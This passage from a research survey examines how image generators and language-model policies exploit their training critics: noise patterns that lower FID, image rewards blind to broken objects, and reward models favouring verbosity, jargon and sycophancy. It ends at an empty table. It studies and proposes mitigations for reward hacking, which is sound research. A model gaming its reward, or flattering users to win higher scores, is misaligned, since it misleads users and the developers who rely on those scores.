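For pMF and iMF, which already made images in one step, training on FID also improved the average ratio. Yang and colleagues describe the smallest pMF's images as visibly better after training. Optimising a flawed critic is therefore not always harmful. Some of the gap between real and generated features comes from genuine faults in the images, and while those remain, lowering FID can correct them.

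JiT got worse on average, although the critic was the same. The comparison puts JiT at a disadvantage, because its "before" figures are for images made in 50 steps, and the training had to turn it into a one-step generator. Without that training, the medium-sized JiT has an FID of 292 when it generates images in a single step. But all three families ended with nearly the same FID and very different average ratios, so FID alone could not have shown which generators still had serious faults.

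Seventeen participants cast 2,929 votes on pairs of image grids and preferred the retrained generators to the originals in all three model families. The retraining combined three distances, computed with Inception, SigLIP (trained on images and captions) and MAE (trained to fill in missing parts of images), so the votes don't test FID alone. Participants still preferred real photographs to the best generator, whose FID of 0.77 was better than the photographs' own, so beating real photographs on FID is little evidence that people will prefer a generator's images.

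FID can also rise when images get better. Training pMF-B on the SigLIP-based distance lowered the average ratio from 13.70 to 5.85 and improved the structure of objects, but a developer who relied on FID would have discarded the model because its FID rose from 3.31 to 7.71.

In a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times larger than usual. The model's FID was 2.09, still better than the original 3.31, but its images had unnatural colours and clear artefacts, and the average ratio rose to 50.66.

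### A noise pattern that lowers FID

In *AdvFD*, four months after FD-loss, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched directly for an exploit. They froze pMF-B and optimized one fixed pattern, added to all its images, solely to lower FID. The resulting pattern was visible high-frequency noise that made the images look worse but lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

They call this a blind direction of the Inception features, but the pattern improves FID, so it is another spurious preference. One possible reason is that pMF-B's images contain too little fine detail, as images from pixel-based diffusion models often do. Adding noise might then move their average features closer to those of photographs. Comparing the reduced spectra of the images with and without the pattern would test this.

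In a separate experiment, Gao, Zhou and colleagues trained JiT-B on FID. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception-based distance fell by 29.4%, while a CLIP-based distance not used in training rose by 8.5%. Their samples from generators trained with FD-loss also show pronounced artefacts.

The noise test shows that FID could be exploited, but not that the generator learned the same exploit in training. The evidence therefore doesn't support using the noise pattern to predict those artefacts. The test used pMF-B, whereas the training run used JiT-B, and the researchers did not compare the pattern with the trained generator's artefacts, either by eye or by frequency. They also optimised the pattern's pixels freely, which can produce exploits that no generator would learn.

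The pattern also explains only part of training's effect. It lowered pMF-B's FID by 0.75, while training the same generator on FID lowered it by 2.54. To compare the two effects directly, a researcher could generate images from the same random inputs before and after training, average the differences, and check whether the result resembles the noise pattern. Averaging would hide any artefacts that vary from image to image, so the researcher should also compare the spectra.

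### How closely the exploits match the audit

The 2022 audit measured a frozen critic well before large-scale training, so it came early enough to count as a forecast. But the general danger was already known, because Mathiasen and Hvilshøj had reported artefacts in 2020.

The audit was less successful at predicting which exploit would appear. It found that FID rewards changes in the mix of ImageNet classes that people can't see as improvements. But the artefacts of 2026 are visible, and they appeared in generators trained on ImageNet itself, where the classes fit the subject of the pictures. Neither the heat maps nor the reselection test pointed to high-frequency noise. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) came closer, because it reported that small pixel changes can fool FID. It also found that FID was harder to fool when the Inception network had been trained to resist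 such changes.

The audit did predict how other critics' scores would change. In the reselection test, the distance based on another ImageNet classifier fell about half as far as FID, and the CLIP-based one hardly fell. Yang and colleagues' figures for training on FID alone rank the distances in the same order, with ConvNeXt, which also learned ImageNet's classes, as the held-out classifier.

| Method of lowering FID | FID | Held-out ImageNet classifier | CLIP |
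|---|---|---|---|
| Reselecting faces, 2022 | −66% | −37% | −4% |
| Training pMF-B, 2026 | −76% | −35% | −10% |
| Training JiT-L, 2026 | −70% | −26% | −2% |

The images and generators differ, and nobody had written down a prediction, but a reader of the audit could have expected most of the improvement to disappear when measured with CLIP.

The audit's most specific finding suggests that a face generator trained on FID alone would reproduce the correct frequency of bow ties and seat belts before it corrected faults in faces. This has not yet been tested. A researcher could list the classes that are too rare or too common among the generated portraits, train on FID, and check whether the frequencies of those classes change first. The researcher could then use the CLIP-based distance and human viewers to check whether the faces had improved too.

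### Replacing part of the frozen critic with an adaptive one

Gao, Zhou and colleagues attribute the exploits to the critic never changing. Their method, AdvFD, keeps the three frozen networks used in FD-loss and adds a trainable copy of Inception. Every second step, training adjusts this copy to increase the distance between real and generated images. The generator learns to reduce both the frozen distances and the new one. If it begins to produce an artefact that the frozen networks don't detect, the trainable copy can learn features that reveal it.

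Such a critic can cheat. If it doubles all its features, the Fréchet distance becomes four times as large, although it has learned nothing new about the images. To prevent this, AdvFD rescales the features $\psi(x)$ before it computes the distance:

$$\bar\psi(x) = (\psi(x) - \mu)\,(\Sigma + \epsilon I)^{-1/2}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the real images' features, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by values near zero. This step, called whitening, gives every feature a standard deviation of about 1 across real images. For example, if a feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the generated average is off by 1, the whitened error is 0.5. Doubling the feature doubles both numbers, so the whitened error stays at 0.5. Without whitening, training broke down and FID rose to 10.69.

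The next table compares several ways of training JiT-B. The held-out ratio averages over only ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which none of the methods used as a frozen training target.

| Training of JiT-B | FID | Held-out ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 50 steps per image | 3.71 | 15.06 |
| Three frozen critics (FD-loss) | 1.00 | 8.45 |
| The same, trained for longer | 1.71 | 8.63 |
| Plus the extra copy of Inception, frozen | 1.62 | 8.71 |
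| Plus a discriminator for small patches | 0.90 | 8.90 |
| Plus an adaptive critic from diffusion distillation | 1.77 | 6.75 |
| Plus the trainable copy (AdvFD) | 0.79 | 6.03 |

The comparison between the frozen and the trainable copy is the most informative, because the two runs have the same networks and take equally long. Only the trainable copy helped. But FID got worse in both the frozen run and the longer run even though it was part of the loss, so something besides exploitation must have gone wrong in them. This makes them imperfect controls, and AdvFD's advantage over ordinary FD-loss is a safer measure of its benefit.

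An adaptive critic is not enough by itself. The patch discriminator improved FID slightly but made the held-out ratio worse. This seems to conflict with the 2020 result, in which a discriminator prevented artefacts, but both results could hold if a discriminator can suppress visible artefacts without improving the held-out distances.

The benefit also depended on the generator. AdvFD lowered the held-out ratio by 41% for JiT-L and 34% for JiT-H, but by only 6% for pMF-L and 7% for pMF-H. FD-loss had left the pMF models with much smaller errors, so there was less to correct. Gao, Zhou and colleagues support their claim of better images with samples and held-out distances, but not with a study of human preferences.

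Inception made the best trainable critic, even though the frozen version was easy to exploit. Trainable copies of SigLIP and MAE gave held-out ratios of about 7.4. Gao, Zhou and colleagues think these two networks are less sensitive to fine texture because they split images into patches and then combine information from the whole image. Resolution may also matter. SigLIP and MAE, like the DINO discriminator described earlier, received 256-pixel images shrunk to 224 pixels, which removes the finest detail, while Inception received images enlarged to 299 pixels.

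### Choosing a held-out critic

A held-out critic is useful only if its blind spots differ from those of the critic used in training. ResNet-50 would have been a poor choice for the reselected faces. Its distance fell by 37%, probably because Inception and ResNet-50 had learned the same ImageNet classes, and a drop that large looks like a real improvement. The distance measured with CLIP fell by only 4%, which was a much better warning. But the CLIP model that Yang and colleagues used takes images 224 pixels wide, so it can't check the finest detail in larger images.

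A critic becomes less useful as a check once it is added to the loss. For the largest JiT trained with AdvFD, the average ratio was 2.93 over the three held-out networks but 1.80 over all six, because the full set included the networks used as training targets. Even choosing settings by their held-out score optimises that score a little, so a developer should reserve one critic, or a group of human judges, for the final evaluation.

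### Splitting the distance by direction

The heat maps show where in an image FID is sensitive, but not which differences make up a particular generator's score. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. They start from the cheapest way of moving the real images' fitted Gaussian onto the generated one. If this moves a point $x$ to $T(x)$, the contribution of a direction $w$ of length 1 is

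$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^\top (x - T(x))\right)^2\right]$$

The contributions from any full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance. With this method, one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the FID between images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. That direction runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, and the generated images were too simple.

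When the generator took more denoising steps, its pictures scored higher on ImageReward, but their FID got worse. About two thirds of the increase in FID came from the same direction, because the extra steps made the compositions even simpler. Training on this FID should therefore push the generator towards busier scenes, which would match COCO better but might not please a user who asked for a picture of one dog.

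This is closer to a forecast than a heat map is, because it depends on the generator's present errors as well as the critic's features. It still leaves out how easily the generator can change in each direction. It can also correct a mistaken guess about what a metric penalises. The paper introducing Protein FID, a version for protein structures, partly attributed one generator's poor scores to missing beta sheets, a common structural element. For a newer generator, Lee and Kim found that the contrast between sheets and helices accounted for only 5.5% of the distance, while a direction related to overly regular structures accounted for 66%.

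The method gives a testable forecast for video. The Fréchet Video Distance usually relies on I3D, a network trained to recognise actions. Lee and Kim blurred each frame of real clips differently, which made the clips flicker. With I3D's features, the main direction for flicker accounted for 2% of the distance, and the main direction for blur accounted for 33%. With the features of VideoMAE-v2, a newer video network, the figures were 47% and 6%. A generator trained on the I3D version should therefore be more likely to keep flickering than one trained on the VideoMAE-v2 version. Lee and Kim did not train a generator on either version.

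## Image reward models that do not penalise broken objects

FID scores whole sets of images, but developers of text-to-image generators also train against reward models that score one image at a time, usually with its prompt. In January 2026, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reported that none of the existing reward models it tested reliably penalised broken objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

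### What each critic learned to notice

Preference models learn from people's choices between images made for the same prompt. If the critic gives the chosen image a score of $r_w$ and the rejected one $r_l$, the usual training method treats the probability of that choice as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

and adjusts the critic to make the observed choices as probable as possible. A lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%. Two common preference models, HPS and PickScore, are versions of CLIP trained on such choices. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) explains that PickScore learned from about 500,000 choices collected on a public website. ImageReward, which builds on a similar network called BLIP, learned from about 137,000 expert rankings. Those experts also scored each image's fidelity, so ImageReward should respond more to broken objects.

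*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the score of an image $x$ for a prompt $c$ into two parts, $r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$, where $a$ depends only on the image and $m$ depends on how well the image matches the prompt. If people usually choose the prettier image, a critic trained on their choices can predict them from $a$ alone and learn little about $m$.

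To test $m$ separately, Su and colleagues gave each critic one image with a correct and an incorrect caption, so that $a$ cancelled out. On two sets of questions about where objects were, CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 chose the correct caption 49% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. HPSv3, a newer preference model built on a multimodal language model, reached 86% on one of these sets, but the underlying model had scored 97% before preference training.

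Object detectors are a second kind of critic. Grounding DINO looks for the objects named in a prompt, and the reward depends on whether it finds them. A racket with a bent frame is still recognisable as a racket, so the bend probably has little effect on detection. Objects are also easier to detect against a plain background, so the reward could spuriously favour simple scenes.

A third kind is a multimodal model that answers a question about the picture, and the score is the probability of a particular answer. One such critic, ORM, judges whether an image matches its prompt. A cow with five legs still matches "a photo of a cow", so the choice of question can make a critic insensitive to broken objects.

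### Exploits from 2023

The first exploits of image rewards appeared soon after researchers began using reinforcement learning on diffusion models. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DDPO and used it to train Stable Diffusion on the Aesthetic Score, a small predictor that rates an image from its CLIP features. The generator went from making naturalistic animals to making artistic drawings. The predictor had learned from 176,000 human ratings, and the highest-rated images were mostly artwork, so anyone who looked at those images could have foreseen the change.

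Another DDPO reward used LLaVA, a multimodal model, to describe each picture and compared the description with the prompt. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to add text resembling that number to the picture. Researchers had shown in 2021 that written labels can mislead CLIP, which LLaVA uses to process images. This type of weakness was therefore already known, but nobody had used it to predict the exploit.

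Later in 2023, a method called DRaFT passed the critic's gradient directly to the generator. Generators trained this way sometimes lost variety and developed visual patterns specific to the reward.

### Four ways of training Janus-Pro

The January 2026 experiments used Janus-Pro, an image generator with versions of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it for about 3,000 steps using rewards from HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM, or HPS and Grounding DINO together.

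Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or ORM produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects. The detector's and ORM's own scores rose, while scores for aesthetics and human preference fell. The exploits differ by critic, and each is roughly what that critic's training would suggest.

Broken objects appeared in all four settings. A shared insensitivity could explain this.

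### Ties and wrong choices on 202 pairs

To check this explanation, the researchers collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had judged one sound and found artefacts in the other. A critic got 1 point for scoring the sound image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring it lower.

| Critic | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
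| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Ties are direct evidence that a model is insensitive to the difference between two images. The detector gave equal scores to 71% of the pairs, and ORM to 74%. When a model scored the two images differently, it usually favoured the right one.

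Wrong choices are harder to interpret. HPS gives finely graded scores, so it almost never ties, even if the flaw has no effect. Random guessing would get about 101 pairs right, typically within 7 either way, and HPS got 108. Its choices therefore seem to depend on other differences between the images, which again suggests that it is insensitive to the flaw.

The Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, an image quality model, did worse than random guessing would be likely to do. This suggests a spurious preference, though not necessarily for broken objects. The pairs were not true counterfactuals, because the images could also differ in colour or composition, so these critics may have rewarded something that often accompanied the flaws. ImageReward did best, as expected from its training data, but the researchers did not train a generator on it to test whether the generator would produce fewer broken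 objects.

The researchers built the pairs after seeing broken objects in the trained generators' output, so the test explains the fault but did not predict it. Several of the critics had been public since 2023, so anyone who had thought to check for broken objects could have run the same test before training.

### Adding a critic for artefacts

ArtifactReward, introduced in the section on deepfake detectors, uses a multimodal model to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and optimised the prompt using about 200 labelled examples. A program collected the images that the current prompt misclassified, had a language model suggest new wordings, and kept the ones that worked best. The final prompt mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

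ArtifactReward chose correctly on 161 of the 202 pairs, tied on 2 and was wrong on 39, an accuracy of 0.80. The paper does not describe separate test pairs, so accuracy may be lower on new images. ArtifactReward's effect on training is better evidence. The table gives realism scores from WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o judged the pictures.

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
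|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every setting, but it usually lowered the aesthetic score when HPS was also in use, partly because colours became less exaggerated. For the smaller model, the aesthetic score fell from 0.612 to 0.547.

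The table also gives mixed evidence that the original rewards did harm. All four settings raised the smaller model's realism, even HPS with its oversaturated colours. HPS and the detector lowered realism only for the larger model, which started out more realistic. Training on FID had similarly mixed effects. Training probably left existing broken objects in place more than it created new ones.

GPT-4o was not one of the training critics, but it may also have blind spots. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 multimodal models on 475 generated images with obvious defects and 356 real photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 99% of the defects, but it also reported defects in half of the real photographs. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but found fewer than 5% of the defects. Even Gemini noticed, located and correctly described the defect in only 53% of the flawed images.

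These figures don't directly measure a critic like ArtifactReward, which uses the probability of "no" instead of the answer. A model might answer "no" to every picture and still give "no" a slightly lower probability for flawed ones, which is enough to rank them. False alarms could be more serious in training. If hands often trigger them, for instance, the generator might learn to hide hands instead of drawing them correctly.

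### When several rewards help

Combining critics can cancel opposite spurious preferences, but it can't remove an insensitivity that all of them share. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that HPSv2 favours bright, vivid and detailed images, while PickScore favours dim, muted and simple ones. An ensemble of reward models gave more balanced results. If one critic's weight on vivid colour is 0.3 and another's is −0.2, their average is only 0.05. But if both have a weight of zero on broken limbs, the average is still zero. This fits the Janus-Pro result, in which HPS and the detector together still left broken objects.

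Combining reward models also doesn't remove spurious preferences that they share. *E-GRPO* (2026) reports that adding CLIP to HPS counteracted oversaturated colours, but the generator sometimes added unrequested human faces, including in a picture of a jellyfish sleeping in a space station. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training on several rewards made exploits milder and delayed them, but that they could still dominate after long enough training.

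Normalising scores, a common step in reinforcement learning, can also enlarge a very weak preference. The algorithm scores a group of images for one prompt, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. For one of the 202 pairs, HPS gave the flawed image 0.3362 and the sound one 0.3293. If these two images formed the group, their normalised scores would be +1 and −1, the same as if the raw scores had been 0.9 and 0.1. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) notes that HPS and CLIP scores typically differ very little between images for the same prompt, so the division amplifies trivial differences. In *GARDO* (2025), leaving out the division reduced reward hacking. A forecaster should therefore compare a critic's preference with the spread of its scores for a single prompt.

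In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried to combine rewards without giving the generator new ones to exploit. They trained the generator FLUX.2 using a preference model's scores, then added a checklist of the content each prompt requested. A second checklist penalised unrequested additions, but only for prompts that called for strict adherence. A Gemini model compared the trained generator's images with the original's.

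| Rewards used for FLUX.2 | Win rate, preference model trained on 5 million votes | Win rate, PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Plus requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Plus unrequested additions | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Plus exploit detectors, as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Plus exploit detectors, as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |

The detectors came from an examination of 205 failures of the generator trained with both checklists. Ban and colleagues found two recurring exploits, which were garbled text and photographic realism in response to prompts for illustrations. They used a multimodal model to detect both. If $z$ is the normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 when the model detects an exploit and 0 otherwise, the veto replaces $z$ with

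$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

When the model detects an exploit, a score of 1.5 drops to 0, but a score of −0.5 stays the same. The generator gets no extra reward for passing the check. When the same check did add a reward, the win rate fell sharply.

Training with the veto did not beat training with the two checklists alone, but averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without it raised the win rates to 66.0% and 62.6%. Ban and colleagues ran each setting once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

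### Testing image rewards before training

Some blind spots come from what a critic receives as input. ImageReward scores one image at a time, so it can't penalise a generator for making all its images alike. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) used ImageReward as an outside check on a generator during training. In the first 30 steps, the ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.12 on one set of prompts, while a measure of diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179.

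A critic's accuracy on preference benchmarks is a poor guide to when reward hacking begins. *DiT-Reward* (2026) describes a critic that predicts human preferences better than HPSv3 on four benchmarks, but reward hacking began at a similar stage of training with both. Benchmarks can also go out of date. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that HPSv3, which was trained on older generators' images, misranks some images from newer ones.

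Sharpness may be a warning sign of exploitation. Kim and Sim (2026) define it in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* as the drop in a critic's score after the worst small change to an image. They trained Stable Diffusion on HPSv2 and measured sharpness during training. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, neither of which they used for training. But sharpness and exploitation may both simply increase with training time, and Kim and Sim did not test whether sharpness measured at the start predicts what happens later.

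Su and colleagues' caption test gives better evidence about insensitivity. They trained a new critic on ordinary preferences mixed with pairs of captions for the same image, which greatly improved its scores on composition, position and counting. They then used it to choose among 50 images per prompt from the generator SD-Turbo. The chosen images met 64.5% of a benchmark's requirements for objects, positions and numbers, compared with 62.4% for images chosen by the next-best critic. Reinforcement learning also worked better with the new critic than with the others. But images with the correct content could still contain malformed objects. When the prompt asked for four stop signs, only the generator trained on the new critic drew four, and some of them were distorted.

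In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) come closest to forecasting a spurious preference. They used an image editor to vary 40 attributes, such as age, hair and make-up, one at a time in 100 photographs of faces. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for four of the five preference models, including HPSv2.1 (0.68) and PickScore (0.64). For ImageReward, the correlation was only 0.30. The editor may have changed other features too, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness in unedited photographs.

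Mannering and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion on HPSv2.1 and a face generator on PickScore. In both cases, a separate model rated the generated faces as more attractive after training. The researchers also prompted PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. Average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale, so optimising for the critic's score overrode the prompt.

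The audit is a suitable basis for a forecast because its edited photographs did not come from generators trained against these critics. However, Mannering and colleagues recorded no predictions and did not train a generator on ImageReward. Training on ImageReward should have changed the faces less.

The audit would have predicted some side effects better than others. Youth had the second-strongest correlation with PickScore, and training on PickScore did make faces younger. Optimising for HPSv2.1 changed 61 of 300 faces from male to female and 3 from female to male, but gender was not among the five attributes most strongly correlated with the HPSv2.1 score. The shift may have come from a correlation between femininity and attractiveness in the generator's images, which would not appear in a list of the critic's strongest preferences.

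## Language reward models that favour surface features

Mannering and colleagues could audit image reward models by editing attributes of a face. But written answers can differ in any word, so a tester who wants to predict exploits must first choose which features to examine.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten public reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and pieces of words in a language model's fixed vocabulary. There were about 128,000 answers to score for models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

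The smallest of the ten reward models gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "felicity". Capitalising "love" raised its score slightly, from 4.34 to 4.56. The model's lowest-scoring tokens included "murderers" and "ransomware", but also "pathologist" and "blacks". Across the reward models, words for groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people systematically got low scores. Christian and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training reward models to mark down harmful answers.

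The reward models also overvalued common words. Even models from the same developer ranked the tokens quite differently. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trace such differences partly to the language model each reward model was built from. A tester therefore can't audit one reward model and assume the results hold for another.

This method covers every token, but it doesn't extend to longer answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows more than 16 billion two-token answers. The top-scoring tokens also poorly predict what a policy will write. The researchers found that the most likely first tokens from fine-tuned language models were mostly common ones such as "The" and "A".

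### Rewriting answers to change one feature

For longer answers, testers usually choose a feature and make counterfactual pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) chose length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each, exaggerating the feature. In one jargon example, "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis". The model then rewrote the exaggerated answer to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Because the model wrote both versions, its own style should mostly cancel out.

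They computed two rates from $N$ pairs:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the reward model gives the exaggerated answer in pair $i$ the higher score, and 0 otherwise. $h_i$ is 1 if at least two of three human judges prefer that answer, and 0 otherwise. Skew is how often the reward model prefers the exaggerated answer, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority.

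Suppose a reward model prefers the exaggerated answer in 60 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in 50. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the model and people disagree, could be anywhere from 10% to 90% even though these rates are similar. It depends on how many of the 60 pairs are also among the 50. A model that chose answers by coin toss would score about 50%.

The models preferred answers with lists in 89.5% of pairs and longer answers in 60.1%. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across all five features. For the four reward models tested, it was lowest for lists, at about 15%, and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, with length and sycophancy in between. People chose sycophantic answers in about 50% of pairs, and the reward models chose them about as often. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges chose them in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

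Lists had a very high skew but the lowest miscalibration, because people like lists too. Training responds only to the score, so skew is the better guide to which features will become more common, while miscalibration shows which of those increases people would dislike. Neither rate measures the size of the preference. If a reward model scores the answer with jargon 0.01 points higher in every pair, its skew is 100%, but with a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the optimal policy raises the ratio of jargon answers to plain ones by only about 10%. Forecasting therefore requires the average score difference, which a tester can calculate from the same pairs.

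Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train the four reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models magnify such small imbalances.

Part of the increase from 65.5% to 89.5% may come from the test itself. In ordinary training data, responses also differ in accuracy and clarity, which can outweigh the presence of a list. In a counterfactual pair, little differs except the list, so even a weak preference for lists can decide almost every comparison. The comparison with people on the same pairs is better evidence of magnification. On average, the five features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

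### Biases that change direction

Even a well-known bias such as length bias can run in the opposite direction in a newer reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems with three types of answer: correct (171 words on average), incorrect (184) and padded correct (477). A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

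The oldest type of model, based on DeBERTa, favoured padding. Several newer ones penalised it and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Training a policy against these newer models might well make its answers shorter, whereas a forecaster who relied on earlier research would have expected longer ones.

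All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When a correct answer began with this phrase, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also found sycophancy, sensitivity to answer order, and biases for or against the writing styles of particular language models.

Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal features reduced its biases for length, uncertainty and order. This worked less well for sycophancy and style preferences, perhaps because they are entangled with quality and with each other. If so, removing one direction may only redirect the bias. The linear forecast, which gives each feature one fixed weight, may therefore also work poorly for sycophancy.

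### Finding features from pairs of answers

In the tests on rewritten answers, researchers chose the features. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose them. This explainer receives two answers and suggests a feature that might have earned one of them the higher score. Another language model adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher score falls, the suggestion passes, and further training makes the explainer more likely to produce similar suggestions.

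For one reward model, 48% of the explainer's suggestions passed both tests, up from 32% before this further training and compared with 36% for GPT-4o. More than half still failed at least one test, so a plausible explanation of a score needs checking.

He and colleagues then applied the method to 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model. After testing and grouping the suggestions, they had six suspected biases. They illustrated each by changing the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

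| Suspected bias | Change to the sentence |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the estimate in other words |
| Polished style | "Anticipate" replaces "expect" |
| Repeating the user's context | Mentions the previous accuracy of 68% |
| Broadening the topic | Adds a remark about other measures of performance |
| Decisive wording | "Should expect" replaces "can expect" |
| Numerical uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

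The last bias seems to conflict with the penalty for uncertainty that Fein and colleagues found. The two papers tested different reward models, but the wording may also matter. A percentage can make an answer sound expert, while "I'm not entirely sure" makes it sound weak, so "uncertainty" may be too broad to test as a single feature.

To reduce these biases, He and colleagues added the favoured features to answers that people had rejected and trained the reward model to score those answers lower. The model's accuracy on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for superficial preferences, rose from 69.0% to 74.5%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it only to 70.1%. On another benchmark, RewardHackBench, ordinary data produced most of the gain, raising accuracy from 70.2% to 76.2%, compared with 78.7% for the targeted data.

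### Does the policy learn the preference?

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. Optimising answers against a preference model sometimes made them less truthful but closer to those views. Researchers already knew that language models could be sycophantic, so the study explained a known fault more than it predicted a new one.

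In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They trained some policies on the original RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model in which He and colleagues found a preference for padding, and others on a version in which they had edited only the last layer. That layer turns a list of internal features $h$ into a score $r = w^\top h + b$.

They worked with seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. For each attribute, they estimated the direction $C$ along which the internal features vary with it, then changed the weights to

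$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the new weights have no component along $C$, so the score no longer varies linearly with the model's internal measure of the attribute. For each attribute, the researchers chose the $\lambda$ that changed scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than 2 percentage points. BiasReducer then combined up to four edits, prioritizing the attributes that most influenced scores in a new dataset.

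In the first test, best-of-N, both versions chose from the same candidates. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the winning answers were verbose.

| Policy | N | Verbose winners, original reward | Verbose winners, edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 65% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 64% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 65% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 70% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 72% | 57% |
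| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 74% | 62% |

The edit made verbose answers less likely to win in every case. But with the original reward, stronger selection hardly increased verbosity, even though going from 16 candidates to 256 raises the maximum KL divergence from 1.8 to 4.5 nats. Under the linear forecast, verbosity should have risen further. The preference for verbosity may level off among answers that are already long. Without figures for randomly chosen candidates, the table can't show how much the original reward itself increased verbosity. Liu and colleagues report that the edit also reduced sycophancy in this test, but they give no figures.

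In the second test, they trained each policy by reinforcement learning with either the original or the edited reward, keeping the prompts, KL penalty and training schedule the same. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the policies' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy and reward | Quality, 1–10 | Verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
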